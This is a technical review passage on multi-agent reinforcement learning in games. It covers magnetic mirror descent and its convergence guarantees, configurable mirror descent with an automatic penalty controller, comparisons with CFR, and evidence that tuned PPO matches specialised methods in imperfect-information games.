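Now suppose that two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. Their log-odds settle near 4.93 or −4.93, so each player chooses the favoured side with probability 0.993 and the two match about 98.6% of the time. They settle on the left if the sum of their starting log-odds is positive and on the right if it is negative. If both start at exactly 50–50, neither side looks better, so they stay there and match only half the time. This balance is unstable because any small shared lean grows by about 3% per step.

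The last game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability $c$, defecting earns $1 + c$ more points on average than cooperating, so its advantage is always at least 1. Both players' log-odds of defecting settle at about 5.03. They defect more than 99% of the time and average 1.02 points each, compared with the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

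The rule settles down in all four games with the same settings, and NashConv ends below 0.015 in each. A low NashConv does not guarantee a good result, however. The solo agent and the pennies players found nearly the best policies available, but the players in the dilemma received only a third of the payoff they could have had. The coordinating players did well only because both conventions have the same payoff. MMD can also lead the agents to the worthless equilibrium in the earlier cooperative game. The update has no mechanism for choosing among equilibria or for getting a better result than equilibrium play, and Li and colleagues' configurable version is one attempt to add one.

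### What the theorem guarantees

Sokota and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to the first two games but not to the other two. Let $z$ be the joint policy and let $F(z)$ collect the direction in which each player's losses rise fastest. The first condition is that $F$ is *monotone*, which means that for any two joint policies $z$ and $z'$

$$\langle F(z) - F(z'),\; z - z' \rangle \ge 0$$

In a two-player zero-sum game this sum is exactly zero, because a change that helps one player hurts the other equally. In the coordination game and the dilemma it can be negative. The second condition is that $F$ is *smooth*, so that it changes by at most $L$ times the change in $z$. For matching pennies, $L$ is 1, the largest payoff. Finally, $\alpha$ must be positive and the step size must satisfy $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$. If $z_*$ is the point where play settles and $B$ is a measure of distance based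 on the KL divergence, then

$$B(z_*; z_{t+1}) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{1+\eta\alpha}\Big)^{t} B(z_*; z_1)$$

The distance thus shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with each update, which mathematicians call *linear convergence*. Earlier methods of this type had no such guarantee for games with several steps.

The step size must be limited because each player responds to the opponent's old policy while the opponent is also moving. In the proof, the error from this delay is proportional to $\eta^2 L^2$ and the pull of the penalty to $\eta\alpha$, so the pull is strong enough to outweigh the error whenever $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$. A solo agent choosing between fixed rewards has no such delay, so any positive step size would take its log-odds to 5. The limit is also conservative. In the pennies example it is 0.2, but the formula for the spiral gives convergence near the equilibrium for step sizes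 up to about 0.42. Sokota and colleagues also found that steps larger than the theorem permits gave faster convergence in small games taken from positions in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

The bound shrinks more slowly when the penalty is small. With the largest permitted step in a game where $L$ is 1, it halves every 18 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.2, but only about every 1,700 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.02.

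Researchers still have reason to want a small penalty, because the theorem guarantees convergence only to a *regularised equilibrium*, where each player maximises its payoff minus the penalty. With a uniform magnet, this is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but never with certainty. In matching pennies it coincides with the Nash equilibrium, since both are uniformly random, but this is a special case.

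A lopsided version of the game from *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the difference. The first player gets 1 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, all at the second player's expense. At the Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 2/3. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a uniform magnet, the first player's probability settles at about 0.61 and the second's at about 0.70, and NashConv is 0.086. Halving $\alpha$ brings the probabilities to 0.64 and 0.69 and NashConv to 0.045. This agrees with a result in *The Harder Path* (2026) that the remaining exploitability is at most proportional to the penalty's strength.

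### Getting from there to a Nash equilibrium

A programmer can remove this bias by shrinking the penalty over time or by moving the magnet. In the solo example, halving $\alpha$ to 0.1 doubles the final log-odds from 5 to 10. Moving the magnet also raises the log-odds, without weakening the penalty. Each time the agent makes its settled policy the new magnet and continues, the log-odds rise by another 5. After the second round they reach 10, and the agent picks the better action with probability 0.99995.

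Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, proved that repeated resets also work in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose that MMD starts with magnet $\rho$ and settles at $M(\rho)$. For any Nash equilibrium $z^*$,

$$B(z^*; \rho) \;\ge\; B(z^*; M(\rho)) + B(M(\rho); \rho)$$

Each round therefore brings the policy closer to the equilibrium by at least as much as the policy has moved, and only a Nash equilibrium remains unchanged when used as its own magnet. The policies must therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium, though the proof gives no rate of convergence. The proof also assumes that every round runs to completion and that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. The second assumption often fails because some actions are never sensible, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker.

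Accounts differ on what is known about MMD's convergence when the magnet changes or the penalty shrinks. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence result for either case. Kubicek and colleagues write that regularised methods of this family reach a Nash equilibrium in both cases, provided that each player updates a plan for the whole game. Yu and colleagues' theorem settles the question for the magnet under their assumptions. Shrinking the penalty in stages is easy to justify, because the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium within each stage, and the exploitability of that equilibrium falls in proportion to $\alpha$. Shrinking it at every step, as most experiments do, is harder to justify. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) proves a near-optimal rate for a related method with a changing penalty, even when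 players see only their own payoffs, but only for games in which each player makes a single decision.

For games with several steps, the theorem of Sokota and colleagues applies to the sequence form, in which a player updates the plan for the whole game at once. A neural network outputs a policy for one situation at a time, and in 2022 no one had proved that MMD converges when applied separately at each decision point. Liu and colleagues obtained the first such result for a policy-gradient method in games with hidden information, but it guarantees only that some policy reached during training is close to a regularised equilibrium.

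Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, then proved that the final policy approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The number of updates and sample games needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the required accuracy. The players take turns to update, and one learns faster than the other, so it has nearly caught up before the slower one updates again. Before every game, each player also has some chance of picking a random decision point and steering towards it, so that no part of the game goes unexplored. Their method is closely related to MMD but not identical, so the proof doesn't cover the version that Sokota and colleagues tested, in which both players update at once.

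*Optimistic* methods can prevent cycling without penalties. They extrapolate from the last two gradients to anticipate the opponent's next move, and they also converge in zero-sum games without averaging, as *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) recounts. However, their guarantees often require very small steps, and *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that larger steps can make these methods perform worse in games such as Leduc poker. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses a magnet instead of optimism because magnets had already worked with neural networks in large games such as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

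### Small games, and the comparison with CFR

The established method for small zero-sum games with hidden information is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. At each decision point, it computes a *counterfactual value* for every action. This is the expected payoff after the action, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that point. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, so a player keeps learning about situations that its current policy avoids. CFR then adds up, over all rounds so far, how much more each action would have earned than the policy did, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round.

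CFR guarantees only that the average policy approaches equilibrium, although *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) proves linear convergence without averaging for one method built on the same regret totals. CFR is also hard to scale to large games. When it estimates counterfactual values from sampled games, it must divide by the probabilities of rare events, so the estimates vary wildly and destabilise a neural network. A common version avoids this by exploring a large part of the tree in each round. Liu and colleagues calculate that in Stratego this version would have to visit more than 10<sup>200</sup> decision points per round, whereas playing out one game visits at most about 4,000.

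Sokota and colleagues compared MMD with CFR and CFR+ in four games small enough for exact calculation:

- Kuhn poker, which has three cards.
- Leduc poker, which has six.
- Liar's Dice with four-sided dice.
- Dark Hex on a two-by-two board, where players try to connect opposite sides without seeing each other's stones.

They applied the update separately at each decision point, using exact action values. CFR+ performed best overall. Two versions of MMD, one with a shrinking penalty and one with a moving magnet, kept reducing exploitability and performed about as well as plain CFR or better. The authors describe this as the first time a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had matched CFR in such games. In Leduc poker, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 rounds, while an earlier regularised method's best published result was about the same after 200,000 rounds.

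The version with a shrinking penalty needed different settings for different games. For example, its penalty started five times as high in Leduc poker as in Kuhn poker. The version with a moving magnet used the same settings in all four games ($\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a magnet rate of 0.05) and sometimes converged much faster.

MMD did less well when the players had to learn from sampled games, where a sampling version of CFR generally beat it. The comparison was not quite fair, because the CFR players explored with a partly random policy, which keeps the estimates within bounds, while the MMD players followed their current policies. In the small Diplomacy games, MMD improved when it used running averages of past rewards as its action values. These estimates are biased but vary less, much like those of a neural network.

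### Neural networks, with and without an opponent

Sokota and colleagues implemented MMD for larger games by modifying an existing implementation of PPO. They trained it through self-play in Dark Hex on a three-by-three board and in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a form of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks. They also trained ordinary PPO and NFSP (neural fictitious self-play), which learns a best response to the opponent's average past play, for comparison. They could not compute exact exploitability, so they trained a new DQN opponent against each finished policy. The table averages five training runs per method. A score of 1 means that the DQN opponent won every game, and 0 means that it won as many games as it lost.

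| Policy after 10 million steps | 3×3 Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random (no training) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Dark Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.20 means the DQN opponent won 60% of its games. Every MMD run was harder to exploit after 1 million steps than any run of the other two methods after 10 million. MMD also beat both in direct matches. However, a policy that is hard to exploit does not necessarily take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against a bot that always took the first legal move in Dark Hex, PPO averaged 0.92 per game and MMD only 0.66.

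Much of the gap between MMD and PPO probably comes from tuning. Sokota and colleagues tuned the penalty and step size for MMD but ran PPO and NFSP with default settings, and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) later found that tuned PPO performs about as well as MMD. The DQN scores are also only lower bounds on exploitability.

Yu and colleagues tested whether resetting the magnet also helps neural networks. Their program, NashPG, differs from ordinary PPO by about 20 lines of code. Its repeated resets have no formal guarantee in this form. They first varied the penalty's strength in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Both extremes performed poorly, because a weak penalty could not control the noise in training, while a strong one left MMD far from equilibrium and slowed NashPG down. A value of 0.2 worked well for both methods in both games. NashPG typically reached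 lower exploitability than MMD in the games where exploitability could be measured exactly. It also beat MMD in heads-up no-limit hold'em, but direct matches in Liar's Dice and Battleship were too close to show which was better.

Sokota and colleagues tested MMD on solo problems in an appendix to their paper. They trained it on three Atari games and three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared its scores with published PPO scores. MMD averaged 414 in Breakout against PPO's 409, and 21.0 in Pong against 20.6, but fell slightly behind in BeamRider. Two of the robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, did better with MMD, while Walker2d did better with PPO (3,142 against MMD's 2,215). Each average comes from only three runs, which varied widely, so the results show roughly equal performance. Sokota and colleagues did not find this surprising, since their MMD implementation closely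 resembles PPO.

These experiments used the same learning rule for solo and zero-sum problems, but with different settings. For Atari, the step size was 1,000 and $\alpha$ was 0.01; for the robots, they were 10 and 0.0001. In the two hidden-information board games, both numbers shrank during training and ended at 0.05. Some adjustment is unavoidable unless the rewards are first put on a common scale, because $\alpha$ is measured in units of reward. If every reward in the solo example were 100 times larger and $\alpha$ stayed at 0.2, the log-odds would rise to 500 instead of 5, and the magnet would have almost no effect.

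## Can an update rule be configured for all four kinds of problem?

Sokota and colleagues chose the strengths of MMD's penalties by hand. Li and colleagues automate this choice in *configurable mirror descent* (CMD), which uses a more general version of MMD's update rule. The user picks a measure, such as the optimality gap or NashConv, and a controller adjusts the penalties during training to improve it.

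### Several past policies and a choice of distance

MMD penalises distance from two policies, the current one and the magnet. The general version can include other recent policies, and the programmer can choose how to measure distance. If $q_t(a)$ is again the estimated value of action $a$, the next policy is the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, q_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \alpha_j\, D(\pi, \pi_{t-j}) \;-\; \alpha_\rho\, D(\pi, \rho)$$

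Here $M$ is the number of recent policies, $\alpha_j$ is the penalty for moving away from the policy from $j$ iterations ago, and $\rho$ is the magnet, by default the initial policy. With $M = 1$ and the KL divergence as $D$, the update is MMD with a step size of $1/\alpha_0$.

The distance $D$ is a *Bregman divergence*. To define one, the programmer picks a convex function $\psi$, whose graph bends upwards, and sets

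$$D(\pi, \pi') = \sum_a \big[\, \psi(\pi(a)) - \psi(\pi'(a)) - \psi'(\pi'(a))\,(\pi(a) - \pi'(a)) \,\big]$$

Each term is the curve's height at the new probability above the tangent line drawn at the old one, so it is zero when the two are equal. Choosing $x \ln x$ gives the KL divergence and $x^2$ gives the squared Euclidean distance. Li and colleagues also tried other powers and exponentials.

At the maximum, the probabilities satisfy

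$$\pi(a) = (\psi')^{-1}\!\left( \frac{A(a) - \lambda}{B} \right)$$

where $B$ is the sum of all the penalties and $A(a)$ is the action's value plus $\psi'$ of its probability under each past policy, multiplied by that policy's penalty. The *dual variable* $\lambda$ is a number subtracted from every action's score to make the probabilities add up to 1. With the KL divergence there is a simple formula for the result, as in MMD. With most other choices there is none. For $\psi(x) = e^x$ and $n$ actions, for example, $\lambda$ is a root of a polynomial of degree $n$.

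The algorithm therefore finds $\lambda$ with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and uses the slope of the error to improve it. Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0, the current policy is 50–50, and the only penalty is $\alpha_0 = 1$. With $\psi(x) = e^x$, the scores $A(a)$ are 2.649 and 1.649. A first guess of $\lambda = 0$ gives "probabilities" of 0.974 and 0.500, which add up to 1.474. The next guesses are 0.482, 0.427 and 0.426, and the last gives a valid policy of 0.80 and 0.20. In the experiments, the algorithm took 50 Newton steps per update, then raised any probability below 10<sup>−10</sup> to that value and rescaled the policy.

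The choice of distance affects how fast a policy can become deterministic. In the same example, with the KL divergence, the better action's probability is 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two, and never quite reaches 1. With the squared Euclidean distance, the probability is 0.75 after one update and exactly 1 after two, before the floor applies.

### A controller that looks only at the direction

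NashConv involves best responses, so it may not have a usable derivative with respect to the penalties. The controller finds out which way to move them by trial and error:

1. It draws five random directions, each with one number per penalty.
2. For each direction, it shifts the penalties slightly forwards and slightly backwards, and runs one trial update of the joint policy with each version.
3. It scores the two resulting joint policies on the chosen measure.
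4. It adds the direction to the penalties if the forward version scored better and subtracts it if the backward version did.

The controller keeps every penalty between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 1, and all agents use the same penalties. To save time, it adjusts them only once every ten iterations.

An ordinary random search would multiply each random direction by the difference between the two scores. Late in training this difference might be a hundred-millionth, so the penalties would hardly move. In the tests, the penalties under ordinary random search stayed almost constant in every game except Leduc poker, where they drifted towards zero and NashConv stopped falling. CMD uses only the sign of the difference, so a small difference doesn't shrink the adjustment. The adjustments are rather crude, though, because the numbers in a random direction are typically about 1 in size, as large as the whole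 permitted range. One adjustment can therefore move a penalty from one end of the range to the other.

### Fifteen small games

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, GameBench, from small games in the OpenSpiel library.

| Group | Games (decision points) | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Kuhn poker from the first seat (6) and the second (6); Goofspiel (8) | Optimality gap |
| Cooperative | Three versions of Tiny Hanabi (8, 6 and 6) | Optimality gap |
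| Zero-sum | Three-player Kuhn poker (48); two-player Leduc poker (936); three-player Goofspiel (30) | NashConv; also the coarse correlated gap for the three-player games |
| General-sum | Bargaining (178); TradeComm (22); Battleship (210) | NashConv; social welfare |
| Team, two against one | Kuhn poker with two different pairings (48 each); Goofspiel (30) | NashConv between teams |

In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. The solo games are card games against an opponent who plays at random and never learns. The *coarse correlated gap* is the total players could gain by opting out in advance. *Social welfare* is the sum of all players' expected rewards.

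The group names can mislead. Two of the three zero-sum games have three players, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not cover them. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total, so this group is harder in principle than its name suggests. TradeComm, listed under general-sum, comes from research on common-payoff games. The "mixed" group contains only team games, so Bargaining and Battleship are the only mixed-motive games, and no game in the set resembles Diplomacy.

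### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues ran CMD three times on each game, for 100,000 iterations. They compared it with MMD, a Euclidean version of MMD, CFR, CFR+ and a version of their update with fixed penalties. CMD brought the optimality gap or NashConv close to zero in all five groups. It ended with a lower NashConv than the other methods in the two team versions of Kuhn poker and did about as well as the best of them elsewhere. CFR+ was ahead early in most games, but CMD soon caught up.

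CMD usually needed fewer iterations than MMD to reach a similar score. Li and colleagues attribute this to the past policies and the changing penalties, but their settings suggest that part of the gain comes simply from larger steps. MMD ran with a step size of 0.1, which corresponds to a penalty of 10 for leaving the current policy, whereas CMD caps each penalty at 1 and so takes much larger steps. The version with fixed penalties also takes large steps, and it too needed fewer iterations than MMD in most games. CMD also used $M = 1$ in ten of the fifteen games, so its only past policies were the current one and the magnet, as in MMD.

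Leduc poker, the largest game, gives the best evidence for the additions. Neither the fixed-penalty version nor CMD with $M = 1$ could reduce NashConv effectively there, but CMD with three recent policies could. Since recent policies resemble the current one, the extra penalties may have helped mainly by allowing smaller steps.

Without the magnet, CMD diverged in Battleship and plateaued at a high NashConv in Leduc poker and both team versions of Kuhn poker. The magnet slightly slowed learning in the solo and cooperative games, as expected, since those games have no opponent to cycle with.

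No distance measure was best in every game. The KL divergence worked well in all of them, but the squared Euclidean distance did better in six: one solo game, two cooperative games, three-player Goofspiel, TradeComm and team Goofspiel. Solo and cooperative games always have at least one deterministic optimal policy, which may explain why a distance that lets the policy become deterministic quickly has an advantage there. A programmer has to pick a distance for each problem or accept a reasonable default, because CMD does not choose one.

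### Changing the goal

Li and colleagues tested whether CMD is configurable by giving the controller other measures. They tried the coarse correlated gap in the three-player games, because in two-player zero-sum games coarse correlated and Nash equilibria give the same payoffs. In Kuhn poker, CMD closed the gap in far fewer iterations than the other methods. In Goofspiel, only CMD without its magnet kept up with full CMD. The researchers also repeated their search for the best $M$ and the best size of trial shift, so changing the goal took more than naming a new measure.

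When the goal was social welfare, Li and colleagues kept the existing settings, and CMD matched or beat the other methods in all three general-sum games. In Bargaining and TradeComm it still reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, though more slowly than when the goal was NashConv. In Battleship it achieved higher welfare, but the players did not reach an equilibrium. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare needs further research.

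The controller has limited power over the outcome because it changes only the penalties, while each agent still updates towards its own reward. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If both players start at 50–50, defecting has the higher value, so the update makes it more likely than cooperating. After that, the past policies favour defecting too, so the players are never more likely to cooperate than to defect, whatever the penalties and whichever distance measure of this type is used. In the long run, the controller can do most for welfare by holding the magnet's penalty at its maximum of 1. With the KL divergence, the players then cooperate about 23% of the time and average 1.63 points each. A user who asked for high social welfare would get this cooperation only because the players act a little more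 randomly, since they haven't learned to cooperate.

### The cost of the controller

Comparing the methods by number of iterations favours CMD because its iterations are slow. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also compared the methods by the number of joint actions processed, counting CMD's five times. Their conclusions still held, but CMD compares less favourably on running time. The estimates below combine their timings for iterations with and without an adjustment, assuming that one iteration in ten includes an adjustment.

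| Time for 100,000 iterations | MMD | CFR+ | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo Kuhn poker, first seat | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Battleship | 16 minutes | 41 minutes | 7 hours |
| Leduc poker | 1.2 hours | 2.7 hours | 32 hours |
| Team Kuhn poker, first pairing | 3.5 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 hours |

Some of this computing time is avoidable. In Leduc poker, even the fixed-penalty version takes about 12 times as long per iteration as MMD because it uses Newton's method, but with the default KL divergence, a simple formula would give the same policy.

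The computation needed to score trial policies is harder to avoid. In solo and cooperative games, the controller needs only an accurate value for each trial policy, because the best possible reward cancels out when the controller compares two optimality gaps. For NashConv, however, it needs every player's best response to every trial policy, and in a large game it would have to estimate these from sampled play. The sign rule would then become a weakness, because a tiny difference caused by noise moves the penalties as far as a real one.

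This problem already affects the team games. Computing a team's exact best response was too difficult, so Li and colleagues approximated it with 100 updates of MMD, starting from the team's current policy. They note that this gives only a "better response". The reported NashConv can therefore be too low, particularly when teammates could gain by changing together but not separately, because methods such as MMD can get stuck there. CMD's clearest wins come from these games, and its controller optimised this same approximate score.

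### Which parameters stay the same?

If "one set of parameters" means only the objective that the household robot's user specifies, CMD does what Li and colleagues intended, since the same procedure runs on all the games. But their results do not show that the same settings work in every game. The penalties change during training, and the researchers chose $M$ and the size of the trial shift separately for each game, after comparing six combinations on the same games they reported. MMD used the same settings in all fifteen games and still came close to CMD in most of them, so this benchmark provides better evidence for shared settings with MMD than with CMD.

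NashConv depends on every agent's rewards, so a robot that used it to learn a card game would need a model of what its owner wants as well as its own objective. That is easy when the rules fix the payoffs, but not when a family is deciding who does the dishes.

Li and colleagues give no proof that CMD converges. They point out that existing proofs use closed-form updates, whereas CMD computes its updates numerically. A proof would also have to account for penalties that depend on the controller's random trials. Related theory covers parts of the problem. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) bounds the error of a similar update in games close to potential games, but with fixed penalties. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) shows that changing the learning rate during play can reduce regret in games with any mix of interests, though low regret guarantees only a coarse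 correlated equilibrium.

### Work since 2024

No one appears to have published a direct extension of CMD, an independent replication or a version with neural networks, but other researchers have worked on several of its components.

The controller most closely resembles methods that adjust the settings of other game-solving algorithms. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) learns a policy for setting the hyperparameters of PSRO, a method that builds a growing collection of policies for each player. It distinguishes settings that require only the table of results between those policies from settings that depend heavily on the game itself, such as poker or football, so even an automatic tuner may need some information about the game.

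Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, question whether a controller is necessary. They studied variants of CFR that average the policies from all iterations but give less weight to early, poor ones. At iteration $t$, these variants multiply the running total by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$. With the usual $\gamma = 2$, this factor reaches 0.9 within 19 iterations, so early policies keep much of their influence. An earlier method took 24 hours on 200 processor cores to train an agent to vary $\gamma$ and two similar settings during a run. Zhang and colleagues instead start $\gamma$ at a high value, such as 30, and lower it on a fixed schedule. They derived their schedules from three small games and tested them on 17 games, including large poker games, without tuning them to each game. The schedules outperformed earlier methods, often by many orders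 of magnitude for the same running time.

All of those games were two-player and zero-sum, so the result does not show that one schedule could serve every category. Li and colleagues had tried two simple schedules for their own penalties, and neither was best across GameBench. But the comparison suggests that researchers could save computation by doing the scoring once, on small games, and reusing what they find. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) takes this idea further. Its system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to rewrite the code of CFR and PSRO, and keeps the versions with low exploitability on a set of test games. The finished algorithm needs no controller to measure exploitability while it runs.

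Li and colleagues also suggested representing $\psi$ with a neural network so that the algorithm could learn a suitable distance for each category. Two later projects learned distances, but for problems with a single decision maker. *Learning Mirror Maps in Policy Mirror Descent* used an evolutionary search to find functions that improved on the usual choice, starting with a simple grid world. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) applied the idea to training language models to reason. A hand-designed squared distance raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.5 percentage points to 86.7%. Models trained with learned distances scored about 60% on a programming test, but randomly initialised networks provided most of the benefit, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

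Li and colleagues wanted GameBench to include larger games, measures such as fairness, and language models as competitors. *VS-Bench* (2025) tests models that process both images and text on cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games, including three based on social dilemmas, which GameBench lacks. But it evaluates existing models and does not compare learning rules. Li and colleagues' most ambitious request was for a deep-learning algorithm that could solve every category. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* provides some of the relevant evidence from more than 7,000 training runs, but only for zero-sum games.

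## Do ordinary policy-gradient methods hold up in larger games?

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 for solo problems such as Atari games and simulated robots, and it doesn't account for other agents learning at the same time. Specialists in cooperative games and in zero-sum games long treated it as a baseline that their own methods should beat, but carefully tuned PPO has turned out to be hard to beat in both fields.

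### Cooperative games

The simplest way to use PPO in a cooperative game is *independent PPO*, in which every agent runs the algorithm on its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. By 2020 most specialists preferred methods that learn the value of the team's joint actions. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) questioned this preference in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* In the challenge, agents fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. Independent PPO matched or beat the leading joint methods with little tuning.

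Chao Yu and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to Hanabi and a football simulator in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They also tested MAPPO, which changes only the *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return so that PPO can compare an action's result with it. Each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations in independent PPO, but information about the whole game in MAPPO. MAPPO needs this extra information only during training, because the finished policies act without a critic. Both versions performed about as well as the specialised methods.

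*SMACv2* (Ellis et al., 2022) later found that policies that see only the elapsed time can win battles on many of the original StarCraft maps. The StarCraft result is therefore weak evidence that agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the game.

Lee and colleagues found cases where training agents independently hurts performance. In one task, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other agent knows, so they have to communicate. Independent PPO and DQN settled at lower scores than the multi-agent methods, but DQN caught up when its network had memory. MAPPO did well without memory, perhaps because its critic received both agents' observations.

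MAPPO also beat the independent methods in a cooperative version of Space Invaders, although the players hardly need to coordinate there. The independent agents were probably not held back by the shared reward, which can confuse an agent by giving it points for its teammate's shot. They did about as well when rewarded individually.

### Why specialists expected failure in zero-sum games

Specialists had stronger reasons to doubt ordinary reinforcement learning methods in zero-sum games with hidden information. Policy-gradient methods can cycle in self-play, as in matching pennies. DQN cannot represent most equilibria because it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always picks the same action is as exploitable as possible. Researchers therefore adapted three older methods that had convergence proofs.

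*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all past policies and adds it to that average. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy is rock, the best response is paper, and it remains paper until the average contains enough paper to make scissors better. The average slowly approaches one third of each. NFSP gives each player two networks, one that learns the best response with DQN and one that imitates the player's past best responses to approximate their average.

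*Double oracle* keeps a list of policies. In each round it solves the small game in which both players must choose from the list, then adds a best response to that solution. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, it adds paper and then scissors, at which point the small game is the same as the full game. PSRO, the deep-learning version of double oracle, trains a new network for each policy it adds.

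Deep versions of CFR use neural networks to estimate regrets. In the simplest versions, these estimates vary wildly because they come from sampled games. ESCHER, a later version, avoids this by exploring with a fixed random policy, but that policy seldom reaches the positions that matter in games between good players.

Fictitious play and double oracle take a lot of computation because finding a new best response each round means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. They may also need many rounds. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran tabular versions for 512 rounds on a version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29, compared with 0.016 for plain CFR and 0.0004 for a CFR variant that discounts early rounds.

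### The policy-gradient hypothesis

That paper mainly set out to test whether these specialised methods are necessary. Magnetic mirror descent's update rule raises expected reward, keeps the policy somewhat random and limits the size of each step. Rudolph and colleagues pointed out that PPO also does all three, as does PPG, a related method that trains the policy and the critic in alternating phases. They hypothesised that, with appropriate tuning, such methods would do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

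Earlier comparisons could not settle this question because most researchers measured exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc poker, with 936 decision points, and used direct matches in larger ones. Direct matches can mislead because agent A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in less than two minutes for five much larger games. It uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree for these games.

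| Game | Game states | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| 3×3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, abrupt | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 1.3 billion | 52.4 million |

In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying another cell.

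The researchers compared seven algorithms: PPO, PPG, MMD, NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, the regularised method behind an earlier Stratego program. For each algorithm and game, they drew 50 random configurations, with most settings between one-eighth and eight times the default, and trained each three times. They then retrained the best five configurations ten times each with new random seeds, because the top score among 50 candidates is partly due to luck. This came to 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps.

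None of the four specialised methods outperformed the ordinary ones. ESCHER was never competitive, while NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases. PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins, but it usually did badly. Its median configuration had an exploitability of about 1 in all four board games, so a worst-case opponent would win almost every time. Even a configuration better than 90% of the others had an exploitability between 0.72 and 0.80.

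PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, later measured all three between 0.11 and 0.14 in the two abrupt games and Liar's Dice. Their versions were better than Rudolph and colleagues' and were trained for longer.

Direct matches gave a similar ranking. The ordinary methods tended to win more against PSRO than a near-perfect equilibrium policy did, because equilibrium play doesn't necessarily exploit a weak opponent.

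### Why earlier tests of PPO went badly

The main cause may be a single setting, the *entropy coefficient*. It sets the size of PPO's bonus for unpredictability and works much like MMD's penalty $\alpha$ with a uniform magnet. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with values between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits solo problems.

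The earlier matching-pennies formula shows that, with a step size of 0.1, play spirals towards the equilibrium only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it spirals outwards, and its distance from the equilibrium grows by about 28% on each of the first few circuits. The threshold depends on the game and the step size, but a researcher who kept the default $\alpha$ for solo tasks could easily have concluded that PPO does not work in such games.

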